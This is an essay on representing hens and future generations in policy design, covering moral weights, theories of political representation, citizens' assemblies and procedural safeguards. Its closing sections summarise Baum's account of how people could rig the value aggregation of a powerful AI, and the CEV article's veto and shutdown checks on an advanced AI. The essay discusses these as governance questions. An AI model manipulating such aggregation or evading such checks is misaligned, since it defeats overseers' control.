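Say she considers two theories. Hedonism gives a hen's unit a weight of 0.332, and a rival theory gives it a third of that, about 0.111. If she thinks hedonism is 40% likely, the average is 0.199 and the policy passes, but at 41% the average is 0.201 and it fails. Hardly anyone could defend being 41% rather than 40% confident in hedonism.

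Averaging keeps a designer from relying entirely on her favourite theory, and it works tolerably well if the theories measure value in similar units and the result is far from the threshold. But many theories don't share such units. Someone who believes that killing a hen violates the hen's rights may refuse to say how many units of human welfare would make up for it, and the designer must then invent an exchange rate or leave the theory out. An extreme theory can also determine the result even if she thinks it unlikely. If she gives a 1% chance to a theory on which one unit of a hen's welfare counts for 50 units of a human's, that theory adds 0.5 to the average, which is enough by itself to decide the case.

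She also has to choose whether to average the discount rates or the values they produce. Suppose she thinks Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's 5.5% are equally likely to be right. The average rate is 3.45%, at which the million dollars of harm counts as about $33,600. But if she calculates the harm's value at each rate and averages the results, she gets about $127,000. The second method tends to give the distant future more weight, because the lower rate contributes almost all of the total. It seems better here, since she is uncertain about how much the harm should count, but she can't derive that choice from the numbers alone.

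### Options that win under every plausible weight

Sometimes the designer can avoid the dispute by finding a better option. Suppose the farm could use some of the people's gains to protect the hens, so that each of the 100 people gains 0.9 units and each of the 1,000 hens loses only 0.05. The total is 90 − 50w, compared with 100 − 500w for the original policy and zero for doing nothing. The new version is better than doing nothing if w is below 1.8 and better than the original if w is above about 0.022, so it is the best of the three for almost the whole range that Rethink Priorities gives for chickens.

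This is the most convincing of the four replies when such an option exists, because people who disagree deeply about hens can support the same choice for their own reasons. For example, the producer's and the abolitionist's proxies both asked for the fans to be repaired.

The designer still has to decide which weights are plausible. The published range for chickens starts at 0.002, and anyone who takes a weight that low seriously should prefer the original policy. Somebody also has to think of the better option, and people have to be willing to give something up for it, in this case a tenth of each person's gain. In other cases, such as the two droughts that compete for the same groundwater, no better option exists, and the choice has to rest on a weight or on a procedure that both generations would have reason to accept.

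## What representation requires when the represented cannot answer

A member of parliament votes on hundreds of bills, and most of her constituents have never heard of most of them. She has to judge what is good for her constituents, and another member in her seat would sometimes judge differently. Few people conclude from this that she represents only herself. Defenders of proxies argue that someone who speaks for hens or future people is in the same position, so the proxy's reliance on their own judgment is no special defect.

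### Acting in someone else's interest

Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* is the classic account of political representation. In Pitkin's broadest sense, representing something means making it present although it isn't literally there. A map does this by resembling a place, and a flag by symbolising a country. A legislator does it by acting for people, which Pitkin defined as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

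Acting in people's interest can conflict with responding to them. Suppose a town's voters want to keep open a factory that is poisoning them. A *delegate* would vote to keep it open because they asked her to. A *trustee* would follow her own view of what is good for them. In this debate, "trustee" describes how a representative decides, whether or not she holds a vote or veto. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role to the voters of Bristol in 1774, telling them that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them. Pitkin's definition allows a good deal of independent judgment, but under it a representative who often goes against people's wishes needs a good explanation.

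Hens and future people issue no instructions, so nobody can be their delegate. A proxy who follows substituted judgment comes closest, but she has to work out for herself what instructions they would give. If legislators may rely on their own judgment, doing the same isn't enough to condemn a proxy.

Pitkin's account gives proxies less support on responsiveness. She thought the represented must be able to act and judge for themselves, and that looking after someone is different from representing them. By that standard, a vet who looks after hens can't fully represent them.

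Traditional theories have two requirements that serve a similar purpose. *Authorisation* means the people a representative speaks for have appointed her, and *accountability* means she must answer to them afterwards. In *Enfranchising the future*, González-Ricoy and Rey (2019) connect these requirements to how we attribute a representative's actions to the people she represents. When Congress passes a law, we say that the American people have acted through it, but if a vet persuades the owner of an egg farm to repair the fans, nobody says that the hens repaired them. González-Ricoy and Rey point out that we don't attribute the actions of guardians and advocates to those they act for, so a proxy can escape part of the objection by claiming only to look after hens, not to speak for them.

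How much a proxy needs to claim depends on why the absent party is being represented. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, distinguishes two reasons for representing future people. One is that they may be treated more fairly as a result, in which case we can judge a representative by her results. The other is that a democratic decision should include everyone it affects. The lack of authorisation matters more for the second reason, because a representative whom future people never chose may protect them well without giving them any say.

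### Representatives whom the represented did not choose

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, democratic theorists have emphasised authorisation and accountability because they have mostly studied people in public office. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld offered a more general definition in 2006, in which a representative is whoever the relevant audience accepts as standing in for a group to perform some function. The audience need not be the group itself, so if other governments deal with whoever controls a country's army, that person represents the country even if its citizens never chose him.

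González-Ricoy and Rey apply Rehfeld's definition to a 1993 case in which the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children, through their parents, sue to stop the government from issuing logging licences. The children sued for themselves and for generations not yet born, and the court found "no difficulty" in allowing it. They represented future Filipinos under this definition because the court accepted them in that role.

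The definition also applies to hens. If the farm's board accepts the vet as their spokeswoman, she represents them. The owner's nephew would also represent them if the board accepted him, even if he were unsuited to the role. Rehfeld explains how someone can be a representative without being chosen by the represented, but being a representative doesn't make someone a good one. The audience may not be much of a check either, since the owner could pick the vet and then approve his own choice by accepting her as the hens' representative.

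Rehfeld thinks an audience may use any rule to decide whom to accept as a representative. González-Ricoy and Rey report that Anja Karnein disagrees, and wants the rule to respect some norms about how representatives should relate to the people they represent. For example, when a Dutch court let the Urgenda Foundation sue the government over its climate policy, it relied on the foundation's stated aim of "a more sustainable society". That aim is at least relevant to future people's interests, unlike control of an army. But the court still had to decide what was relevant, as the designer of any proxy does.

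### Claims that help to create a group

In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) abandons the idea that winning an election settles who represents whom. Politicians, campaigners and celebrities constantly claim to represent others, and people accept, dispute or ignore these claims.

Saward divides a claim into five parts. Suppose an animal charity tells a supermarket that the charity's vet speaks for hens who need more space. The charity is the *maker* of the claim, and the vet is its *subject*, the claimed representative. The *object* is the charity's portrayal of the hens as birds that need more space. The *referent* is the actual hens, and the *audience* is the supermarket.

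Saward bases his criticism of Pitkin on the gap between object and referent, and he thinks she took the represented for granted. Delegates and trustees both need to know what people want or need, but in *Representation* (2006), a chapter on green politics, Saward writes that representatives have to read interests into a constituency and can't just read them off. This is true of voters as well. Before the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration, but Saward thinks the vote largely did not support this portrayal.

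Saward then examines theorists who want to represent nature. Andrew Dobson proposed special members of parliament for animals and future people, and described a species' interest as having what it needs to survive and flourish. Saward points out that this is Dobson's own portrayal and that others are possible. Chickens are in no danger of dying out, partly because farms breed so many of them. A proxy for the species could report that its survival is secure while a proxy for individual hens reported that they had sore feet. So the designer can settle much of the argument by deciding whether the proxy represents a species or individuals.

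John Dryzek suggested that people should listen to signals from nature, and Saward replied that listening makes the job sound too passive. The sound detector in Cyprus literally listens to hens, but its designers had to decide what it should flag, and they chose departures from the usual noise.

Claiming to represent a group partly creates that group. People born in 2090 and 2190 may disagree about debt, energy and forests, but a commissioner for "future generations" can make them seem like one group with one opinion.

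In *Rethinking representation*, Tanasescu (2014) extends Saward's theory to non-humans. According to Tanasescu, someone who speaks for an animal mainly gives it a place in politics, much as a painting of old shoes can make people notice them, rather than passing on interests that already existed. The speaker also reveals something about herself. Tanasescu quotes the political theorist Robyn Eckersley, who wrote that when we represent nature we "also represent ourselves and the sort of world we wish to inhabit". Tanasescu considers this relation to ourselves primary.

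The quotation supports critics of proxies, but Tanasescu thinks it also applies to politicians who represent people. A candidate who speaks for "hard-working families" is also telling us what kind of country she wants. If Tanasescu is right, proxies for animals don't differ from politicians in this respect, which supports the defenders' reply.

A theory that doesn't rest on interests makes it harder to say what a bad proxy gets wrong. *Making representations*, a commentary on the book in which Saward developed his theory, raises a related problem. If people create the objects of their claims, it is unclear how anyone can judge those claims against the real thing.

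In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, Fossen separates two senses of "represent" that are easy to confuse. A vet can represent hens by acting for them, and she can represent hens as something, such as birds that dislike noise. Even a properly appointed representative can portray them wrongly. On the egg farm, a simple experiment showed that the trustee who kept voting for dim lamps had given his hens a political identity that didn't match their own preferences.

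There is no such experiment for people in 2150. In *Representing the Future*, Santos Campos (2020) argues that their would-be representatives owe duties to an entity that the representatives themselves have created, so they could attribute anything to it. Santos Campos concludes that nobody can politically represent future persons, and that governments should represent children instead, because people not yet born will share some of children's long-term interests. Many children can at least say when adults get those interests wrong. But a government can't work out from children's interests how to divide groundwater between the people of 2100 and those of 2150.

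### Contradiction and removal

Burke used his judgment in ways that many people in Bristol disliked, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election because he was going to lose. His voters hadn't stopped him from thinking for himself, but they could argue with him while he was in office and replace him.

The comparison with legislators therefore supports the use of proxies less than their defenders would like. A legislator and the hens' vet both use independent judgment, and the legislator's values affect how she votes. But her constituents had some choice over those values when they elected her, and she has to answer to them at the next election, while hens have no say over who their vet is.

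Elections are an imperfect check. A retiring legislator doesn't need to win the next one, and governments make decisions for children who can't vote. But the legislator's constituents can still tell her that she is wrong, and children grow up and can vote against the people who neglected them.

Saward holds that every claim to represent people is open to the reply, "who are you to tell me what I want?" Hens can't make this reply, and people born in 2150 can't make it in time to affect a decision made today. Living people can dispute a claim on their behalf, and a designer can build such challenges into a procedure, but the challengers are proxies too. In a paper also called *Making Representations*, Saward explains that a claim can gain some democratic legitimacy if the appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. Hens and distant future people can't give that acceptance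 while the decision is still open.

Saward also warns that speaking for people can silence them, which matters most when the absent parties could have spoken for themselves. For example, a farm that appoints an advocate for its neighbours may stop asking the neighbours about the smell.

Karnein (2016), as summarised by González-Ricoy and Rey, worries that some representatives of future people may find speaking for the future a convenient way to advance their own agenda, and may neglect their duties to people alive today. The risk arises because these representatives are neither authorised by future people nor accountable to them, and because future interests are uncertain and varied. González-Ricoy (2025) adds that future people can't contradict their representatives.

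Karnein describes only an opportunity, which can exist even if nobody has taken it yet. That makes the claim more careful than Hartwich's claim that spokesmen for the future are ventriloquists.

Future people will have varied interests, which gives their representative more room to pursue her own agenda. Suppose a commissioner for future generations dislikes a planned motorway. Some people in 2080 will probably regret the loss of the forest, so she can speak for them. If she liked the motorway, she could speak for the people who will be glad of a shorter drive. Both groups may well exist, so she could argue either side without saying anything false.

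She would have much less freedom on basic needs. If she told parliament that people in 2080 won't mind lead in their water, nobody would believe her. González-Ricoy and Rey suggest that the lack of authorisation and accountability might matter less if we could predict future interests accurately and check a representative's performance against them. Researchers can do part of this for hens with preference tests. Karnein's worry is therefore most serious when the evidence is poor and the interests conflict.

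### Whom future people would accept

In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams (2022) agree with Saward that representatives normally need the acceptance of those they represent. Future people can't give it, so Byskov and Hyams propose a weaker condition for representing them, the *hypothetical acceptance criterion*. A legitimate representative must be willing and able to represent future people's interests in a way we can reasonably expect those people would approve of if they could.

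Byskov and Hyams compare this kind of representation to the substituted judgment that a relative makes for an incapacitated patient. In their version, the relative asks what the patient would consider to be in her own best interests, which blurs the difference between substituted judgment and the best-interests standard. The comparison is also less encouraging than they suggest, because surrogates often mistake their own wishes for the patient's.

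Byskov and Hyams also discuss the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection that if a policy is fair to someone, that is already a reason to adopt it, and saying that she would have agreed to it adds nothing. They reply that their argument works even if hypothetical acceptance is only another way of describing fair consideration of future people's interests. That may be true, but then designers are applying their own view of fairness, and the imagined approval of future people adds no further justification.

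Byskov and Hyams admit that the criterion is hard to use by itself, because anyone could claim that future people would approve of her, and such claims would be very difficult to settle. So they derive two more specific criteria from it.

The *epistemic criterion* is about similarity. A representative in climate policy must have lived with the harmful effects of climate change, or with hazards that it will probably make worse. Advisers can give her scientific knowledge, but it is much harder for them to teach her what it feels like to lose a home to a flood.

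The *motivational criterion* requires a representative to be motivated enough to represent future people fairly. People may fake this motivation to gain power, so Byskov and Hyams look for a more reliable sign than what candidates say about themselves. They cite psychological research in which similar experiences often produced empathy, and empathy made people want to help. They therefore rely on shared experience again, and conclude that communities already harmed by climate change are best placed to represent future generations in climate planning.

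Living people have to apply these criteria. To decide who resembles future people, Byskov and Hyams first had to predict what future lives will be like, and they emphasised hunger, disease and extreme weather. An economist might expect people in 2100 to be rich but burdened with public debt, and nominate people who have lived through a debt crisis. Both sides could sincerely say that future people would approve of their candidates.

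Byskov and Hyams partly avoid this problem by limiting their proposal to climate policy and preferring different representatives for different issues. Experience of floods is clearly relevant to flood protection. But climate policy also affects energy prices, jobs and public borrowing. Some future people will suffer more from these effects than from the weather, so someone still has to decide whose experience matters most.

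Present victims may also want different things from future ones. Byskov and Hyams consider the objection that people whose homes are flooding may prefer immediate protection to emissions cuts that mostly help later generations, even if those generations must repay the loans that fund the protection. They reply that policies such as reducing inequality often help both groups, and that victims' empathy would guide their choices.

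This doesn't help much when the two groups' interests conflict, as they do over the loans. The evidence on empathy also comes from rather different situations. Two of the studies that Byskov and Hyams cite are about empathy with rape victims, and feeling for a living person who has suffered as you have is different from making a sacrifice for strangers in 2150.

The proposal reduces the designer's influence in one way. Whether a flood destroyed someone's house doesn't depend on the designer's politics. If he has to choose from people who meet that description, he can't simply appoint a campaigner he agrees with, and a designer with opposite views would have to choose from the same people. He could give up more control by drawing names at random. But his view of the future would still affect the description. Byskov and Hyams leave the balance of power between present and future generations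 to the design of institutions, so a designer would have to decide that too.

So their conclusion partly illustrates the objection, because it rests on a particular view of what will matter to future people. That doesn't mean they were promoting an agenda, and their view may be right. Researchers could test the epistemic criterion by asking people from a flooded village and people from a dry one to predict what the residents of another flooded village want, and then asking the residents. If the flood victims predicted no better than the others, there would be less reason to prefer them as representatives.

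Neither criterion helps much with hens. No human has lived as a hen, and asking which representative a hen would accept means imagining a hen who understands representation.

### Protecting the power to decide

In *Representing Future Generations*, Thompson (2010) tries to avoid guessing what future people will want. We can't be sure they will want national parks, for example, but whatever they want, they will need a way to make decisions together. Thompson therefore argues for *democratic trusteeship*, in which living people act as trustees of the democratic process and protect future citizens' capacity to govern themselves.

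Thompson offers two versions. The less demanding one requires each generation to leave its successors at least as much capacity to make collective decisions as it has. This resembles John Locke's rule that people who take land should leave "enough, and as good" for others. The more demanding version requires each generation to increase its successors' control as far as it can without reducing its own.

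Suppose a town wants to sell its groundwater to a bottling company for 99 years. A trustee for future residents' welfare would have to estimate how much water they will need and what it will cost to bring it from elsewhere. Thompson's trustee could make a simpler objection, that the contract would take the decision away from several generations of voters. She wouldn't need to know who those voters will be, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise in its usual form.

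Thompson suggests independent trustees, partly modelled on the tribunes who defended the common people in ancient Rome. For example, they might stop a measure that threatens future self-government until a court reviews it. Future citizens can't hold these trustees to account, so Thompson would make the trustees answerable to the requirements of their role, an idea that legal guardianship develops further. He acknowledges that trustees might use their power for their own purposes, but thinks they are more likely to have too little.

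This approach needs much less information about future people, and it would sometimes restrain designers on both sides of a dispute. Thompson's trustee could oppose a constitutional amendment banning egg farming for ever, as well as one protecting it for ever. The abolitionist might reasonably object that this isn't neutral, because hens can't govern themselves, so democratic trusteeship protects nothing of theirs and leaves them to the goodwill of future voters.

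Thompson's proposal also leaves more to the trustee's judgment than it first seems to. Thompson wants future majorities to be competent, meaning able to form settled and adequately informed judgments. Schools, a free press and enough food all contribute to this. A trustee who protects all of them has to forecast people's needs again, while one who protects only elections and constitutions can say nothing about poisoned groundwater.

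Preserving people's right to decide doesn't preserve what they will want to decide about, either. In the case of the two droughts, the people of 2100 could vote democratically to use all the water, leaving the people of 2150 with a working parliament but no water to allocate.

González-Ricoy and Rey report that Karnein doubts whether appeals to future people's interest in autonomy avoid the problem. Promoting someone's autonomy usually means respecting their preferences instead of substituting our own judgment. Thompson leaves future citizens free to choose among many kinds of democracy, but he assumes they should have one. That assumption is a value judgment, though designers who disagree about almost everything else might share it. It also has a practical advantage, because people who can govern themselves can correct a proxy's mistakes if the damage is reversible.

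### What remains of the objection

These theories weaken step 6 the most. That step infers that if an outcome depends on the designer's values, it is really just the designer's will. By the same reasoning, every vote in parliament would really just be the legislator's will, because she also has to interpret the people she represents. Anyone who accepts ordinary representation should therefore reject the inference.

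Steps 1 to 5 still hold. Under Rehfeld's definition, hens and future people can have representatives, but they can't appoint or correct those representatives. Saward's account strengthens step 3 because it implies that facts alone don't determine how to portray any group, including voters.

A critic can also replace step 6 with the weaker claim that when the represented can't contradict or remove their proxy, bias and substitution may continue for longer and go unnoticed. This is essentially Karnein's worry, and none of these theories removes it, since they all depend on living people to check the proxy. Rehfeld relies on an audience to accept the representative, Byskov and Hyams on a judgment about whom future people would accept, and Thompson on the duties of a role.

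The weaker claim gives designers a good reason to limit and check proxies, but it doesn't establish step 7, because the hens can't contradict or remove the farm's owner either.

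## Procedures that reduce a single designer's influence

The owner of the egg farm could make all four design decisions alone. He could decide that the hens get a proxy, pick the vet, tell her what to aim for, and choose whether she writes notes or holds a veto. The hens can't complain if he does this badly, so one remedy is to spread the decisions over several people. Courts and constitutions already have procedures for this that designers of proxies can borrow.

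### Sharing out the four decisions

The farm could have several bodies appoint the proxies. For example, the ministry of agriculture, a university and an animal charity could each name three vets to a panel. The owner would then no longer choose who speaks for the hens, and if each body also instructed its own vets, he would no longer set the standard they apply. But whoever created the panel would still have decided that the hens should have one, which bodies would appoint it, and whether the owner must obey it.

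Selection by lot prevents even the appointing bodies from picking their friends. The farm could draw nine names from a national register of vets. But somebody has to decide who belongs on the register, and the draw doesn't settle what standard the chosen vets should follow or give them any power.

Using opposed advocates mainly affects the choice of standard. During an outbreak of bird flu, one advocate could argue that keeping the hens indoors is in their best interests, and the other could argue from substituted judgment that they should be let out. An owner who has to hear both can't settle the question in advance by giving a single vet the instruction he prefers. Each advocate also has a motive to find mistakes in the other's case. But the owner still decides who wins, and someone has to choose which two sides take part.

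Another option is to have different people write the rules and apply them. For example, a legislature could write a welfare standard for hens and leave inspectors to apply it. This keeps legislators from bending the standard to help one farm and inspectors from rewriting it when they dislike the result. But the legislature still decides whether hens count, by what standard and how much, so the rule can be biased even if the inspectors are honest. A welfare index that leaves out space per hen would be biased in this way.

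Publishing reasons doesn't by itself take any of the four decisions away from the owner. He can still override the vet as long as he explains why. He loses some control only if somebody can challenge his reasons before a body with the power to reverse his decision. Since hens can't bring a challenge, a neighbour or a charity would have to do it.

Scheduled review can change all four decisions, because the reviewers may replace the proxy, rewrite its standard, change its weight or add an absent party that the first designer forgot. But the first designer's choices will have had effects for years by then, and a review achieves little if the same designer conducts it.

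Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, recommend that public bodies that look after future people combine several such safeguards: clear but flexible mandates, legal protection, independence, transparency, diverse expertise, accountability and continuing review. They find that most of these bodies rely on advice and publicity and have little binding authority. A government can therefore use good procedures to choose and instruct a proxy and still make the fourth decision, how much the proxy counts, itself.

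Lawrence and Reder (2025) propose tests for proxies in international law in *Criteria for Evaluating Mechanisms for Representation of Future Generations*. They extend accountability to the people to include future generations, and they add a test of "future legitimacy", which judges today's institutions from the viewpoint of people living when climate change is expected to be ravaging the planet. Their tests of effectiveness include intergenerational justice, solidarity and the goals of the Paris climate agreement.

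A reviewer who has to apply published tests has less freedom than one who makes them up. But these tests partly reflect the values of whoever writes them, and an economist who thought wealth was the best thing to leave to later generations would write different ones. Someone alive today also has to imagine the verdict of people in a ruined climate, just as someone has to imagine which representatives future people would accept.

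Legitimacy and effectiveness can also conflict. Byskov and Hyams expect the two to favour the same representatives in climate planning, but on the farm, a resident drawn by lot would be hard to accuse of favouritism and might know nothing about hens' lungs.

### What a larger panel can correct

Suppose each vet on the panel rates the flock's distress from 0 to 100. Her rating can go wrong in two ways. She may share a bias, b, with her colleagues, perhaps because they all trained on crowded farms and have come to see crowding as normal. She may also make a mistake of her own, such as visiting on an unusually quiet day. If these individual errors are independent and average out to zero, with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n ratings has an expected squared error of

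b² + σ²/n.

The individual errors partly cancel out as n grows. The shared bias is in every rating, so it stays in the average. With b = 2 and σ = 6, the results are:

| Number of vets | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 9 | 8 |
| 36 | 5 |

A panel of nine vets has four-fifths less error than a single vet, which is a good reason to have a panel. But no number of vets can bring the error below 4. If they all read the same briefing, or discuss the flock before writing down their ratings, their individual mistakes will also partly coincide, and the error will fall more slowly as vets are added.

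The owner can estimate σ from how much the vets disagree, but he can't detect b that way, because a shared bias doesn't make them disagree.

The shared bias may come from the rule for choosing proxies. If the ministry, the university and the charity must all appoint vets with ten years' experience on commercial farms, they will probably appoint similar people. Some political bodies have the same kind of rule. *Types of institutional proxy representatives for future generations in democracies* identifies 25 permanent public bodies that act as proxies for future people and sorts them by membership criteria into three types, one of which is independent guardians selected for their expertise. Adding more experts from one discipline can correct individual mistakes but not an assumption shared across the discipline.

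Drawing the panel from groups with different biases may reduce the error that remains however large the panel gets. If vets tend to rate the distress two points too low and the charity's inspectors tend to rate it two points too high, a panel with equal numbers of each has no overall bias, and its error approaches zero as it grows. But if the inspectors' ratings are ten points too high, the panel's average is four points too high and its squared error can't fall below 16, so nine vets alone would do better. The owner can't tell whether adding inspectors would help without something to check the ratings against, such as a preference test.

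The formula also assumes there is a true level of distress to find. The producer's proxy and the abolitionist's proxy disagree about whether a painless death harms a hen. Averaging their answers would give a compromise between two moral views, and adding more proxies would mostly change the compromise.

### Assemblies for future people and other species

In a *citizens' assembly*, organisers draw residents by lot, give them evidence from experts, and have them discuss a question and make recommendations. Several assemblies have tried to consider beings who couldn't attend.

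In 2020, researchers ran an online discussion for Satakunta, a Finnish region that was drafting a strategy for 2050. They randomly assigned 55 participants to ten small groups (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2021, *For the Sake of the Future*). Before the discussion, five groups listened to recorded instructions to imagine being at home in Satakunta in 2050, without having aged, and to think about what they would read in the news and discuss with the people close to them. They wrote down their thoughts, then considered what the people of 2050 would want people in 2020 to do. The other five groups had an ordinary discussion.

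Before and after, all participants rated whether the region should plan mainly for its present inhabitants (0) or its future ones (10). The average rating rose from 5.74 to 6.55. It rose about as much without the time-travel recording (0.77) as with it (0.85), so the recording seems to have added little. Participants who heard the recording found it slightly harder to take future people's perspective, though that difference could easily be chance.

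The participants also became slightly more willing to say that living people should accept sacrifices for future ones. Kulha and colleagues then tested this on a concrete choice about floods. Each of three policies would prevent 30 destructive floods, but they divided the benefit differently:

| Policy | Floods prevented in this generation | Floods prevented in the next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
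| B | 0 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 20 |

The assembly made people more willing to plan for future inhabitants in general. But the discussions produced no significant shift towards the policies that favour the next generation, so people were apparently no more willing to accept floods for the sake of those inhabitants.

Even the general result is fairly weak evidence. Everyone took part in a discussion, so we can't tell from the experiment how people's answers would have changed without one. A referee of a draft of *For the Sake of the Future* objected that answers to only two of the eight survey items had changed significantly, which might be noise in such a small sample. The shift on whom to plan for was significant at the 1% level, so it is less likely to be a fluke than the other changes.

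Earlier workshops in the Japanese town of Yahaba had more striking results: according to Kulha and colleagues, groups that imagined themselves in the future set markedly different goals for the town from groups that didn't. Francesca, Bigi and colleagues (2024) report in *Introducing the Unheard* that the mayor declared Yahaba a "Future Design Town" in 2018 and used the method to write its main plan. The exercise may well change what people propose, but the resulting goals aren't necessarily those the town's future residents would choose.

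Satakunta also shows that a lottery can produce a skewed group when people can decline. The researchers wrote to 6,000 residents, of whom 281 volunteered. After the pandemic moved the event online, 70 were still willing and 55 took part, less than 1% of those invited. People with university degrees were overrepresented. The lottery prevented the organisers from choosing participants themselves, but some kinds of people were still more likely to accept the invitation. If those people share a view of the future, holding more assemblies with the same invitation wouldn't remove that bias.

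The Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA), a British charity, had a similar problem in 2025 with an assembly it commissioned on the future of animal welfare. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, the organisers sent 15,600 letters, a fifth of them reserved for households in deprived areas, but fewer than 1% of recipients registered. They then also invited people who had shown interest in earlier assemblies, and balanced the final selection by age, education, attitude towards animals and several other characteristics. Such balancing can reduce a shared bias, as long as the organisers know which characteristics matter.

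The 44 members heard 18 experts and deliberated for about 25 hours. Each recommendation needed 75% support, so 12 members could have blocked any of them, but most passed with more than 90%. The RSPCA paid for the assembly and decided which recommendations to adopt. Several of the assembly's priorities matched existing RSPCA campaigns. The match alone doesn't show whether the charity had been right about public opinion or its choice of topics had guided the members towards its own views.

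The assembly included some animal perspective-taking exercises, but no member served as a proxy for animals. The evaluation measured whether members felt heard, informed and respected. Measuring whether members understood the animals might have been more useful from the animals' point of view.

Other organisers ask participants to play the absent parties. In the *Interspecies Council* method, according to *Bringing the voice of nature into decision-making*, participants "speak on behalf of species, ecosystems, and natural entities". *What's an interspecies council?* describes a session by the River Roding in London with 24 participants, including staff of the British environment department. Participedia notes that they introduced themselves as the river, soil, a tufted duck or a reed warbler instead of giving their own names. Role-playing may help people notice things they would otherwise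 miss, but it doesn't prevent projection, because participants may still express their own preferences when speaking for another species.

The French participation agency Missions Publiques uses similar exercises but claims less for them. It guides people through an imaginary conversation with members of the seventh generation from now, who will be 30 years old in 210 years. For an assembly on water management, it handed out cards describing non-human characters. The agency's *How to Listen to What We Cannot Hear?* says these efforts "do not claim to speak on behalf or represent these entities". The aim is to widen what participants think about.

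This answers Hartwich's charge of ventriloquism quite well. If a participant comes back from the seventh generation opposed to a new dam, he opposes it in his own name and everyone knows it. The designer still has influence, though, because somebody has to write the cards. A card about a salmon that has to swim upstream will prompt different arguments from a card about a carp that thrives in a reservoir. And because participants speak only for themselves, nobody has a duty to argue for the salmon, so it counts only as much as they come to care about it.

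The artists' group Club Real has combined most of the safeguards in one experiment on a patch of green space in Berlin. Ballhaus Ost's *Organismendemokratie* describes a parliament that has met there once or twice a year since 2019 and gives snails, trees and root bacteria the same political rights. A lottery picks 15 species from more than 400, and World Design Capital 2026's *Vortrag* adds that human representatives negotiate their conflicts under a common constitution. Berliner Ratschlag für Demokratie (2024) describes a separate judicial branch that publicly evaluates the parliament and the executive, and where people can bring lawsuits on behalf of other species.

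The project therefore has a lottery, opposed advocates, separate powers and a way to challenge decisions. Its designers still had to sort the species into seven groups for the draw. If each group had two seats, a species would have a one in five chance of a seat in a group of ten, but a one in fifty chance in a group of a hundred. A person also still has to work out what a selected species, such as the sycamore, wants.

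### How people can rig a procedure

In a 2024 paper, Baum examined how someone could cheat such procedures. The paper counts an action as manipulation if it changes society's overall values, as an AI system would calculate them, in a direction that suits whoever takes it. People can do this by changing the design or by interfering once the design is in use.

A designer can cheat by listing several ethically defensible rules, predicting which one will give him the outcome he wants, and adopting it. Publishing his reasons won't necessarily expose him, because he can give a respectable reason and hide the real one. Outsiders can also alter a design by hacking the system or pressuring the people who build it.

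Once a system is in use, people can manipulate it without changing its rules by changing what the rules apply to. Baum imagines a country that builds a very powerful AI to follow the values of everyone alive. A rival country kills the builders' entire population, and the AI then follows the killers' values. Less violent ways to manipulate standing include keeping opponents from voting and, if AI systems themselves have standing, making many copies of one that agrees with you. People can manipulate measurement through propaganda, forced assimilation or tactical voting, in which voters misreport their preferences to get a better result. Baum treats any interference with aggregation as a change to the design.

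Suppose a regional board gives each egg farm a trustee to represent its hens, with one vote per hen, and lets each farmer appoint his own trustee. A farmer could then gain votes by buying hens. If the board sets bedding standards by testing which bedding hens prefer, he could also raise his chicks on wire in the hope that they will avoid litter later. Having different people write and apply the rules would not stop him, because he would be following the rules.

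Some efforts to change people's values or who has standing are good, such as teaching ethics and the campaign for women's suffrage. Baum argues that a designer therefore needs a standard for telling good manipulation from bad, and can't get it from society's overall values, since the manipulation changes those values. One of Baum's suggestions is an AI that mainly maximises total wellbeing and follows society's views where doing so doesn't significantly reduce wellbeing. This would limit the damage from a rigged vote, but only by giving more weight to a value that the designer chose.

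### The power to stop but not to steer

A designer can also let people reject a result without letting them change it. Arbital's article on CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal for a very advanced AI, describes two checks of this kind.

One procedure deals with programmers who look at the AI's plan before it acts. In the article's example, the ancient Greeks build an AI, look at the future it has chosen for them, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They would be tempted to overrule it, but if they refused to look, they might miss a fault that would destroy the world.

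As a compromise, one person could look at the plan and answer only 1 for proceed or 0 for stop. If the answer is 0, the programmers learn nothing else. The article suggests, as an example, putting that person in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

The checker can then stop the plan but can't substitute his own. This limit on his influence depends on how often the programmers may try again. If one plan in ten would suit him, and the programmers revised the AI each time he said stop, he would get a plan he liked after ten tries on average, having steered the result by vetoes alone. The article gives a related warning that a project which needed a dozen attempts to define CEV would probably end up with an answer whose remaining flaws were hidden.

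A checker also has to be able to recognise a disaster. The Greek checker would probably have stopped a good future because nobody in it died in battle.

The other check addresses the possibility that most people would approve of something terrible even after long reflection. The article's example is a world where people may own artificial beings as slaves. The AI would first work out what everyone would want. Separately, it would work out what the project's contributors would want and use those predicted wishes as a yes-or-no vote on the whole plan.

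If the vote is no, the AI recalculates everyone's wishes, leaving out the parts that would act without concern for others if they had unchecked power. The AI then holds a second vote based on the contributors' predicted wishes, and shuts down safely if the result is no again. The article calls the exclusion poetic justice, since someone who thinks it is fine to ignore other people has little basis for objecting when the AI ignores him.

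This limits the contributors' influence, since they can't write their own plan. But the article weights contributors by how much they contributed without specifying how to measure contribution, so a designer could give a funder more votes than an engineer or the reverse. The designer also has to decide what counts as concern for others, and the answer could change a great deal depending on whether "others" includes hens.

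The effect of a veto also depends on what happens after a rejection. In the CEV proposal, the project shuts down and its programmers think again. But if the egg farm's neighbours could reject the owner's annual plan, and last year's plan then stayed in force, he might not mind losing the vote. Somebody has to choose this default, and that choice can favour one side as much as the plan does.

### Who chose the procedure?

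Somebody also had to design these safeguards by choosing the appointing bodies, drawing up the register, writing the cards and setting the default. Another procedure could make those choices, but somebody would have to set that one up too. Baum's example of men voting on whether women could vote shows that even a large improvement in a procedure can start from an unfair one. According to Baum, the political scientist Mahendra Prasad uses the term "democratic imposition problem" for the problem of keeping a procedure legitimate even though its design has to impose some values.

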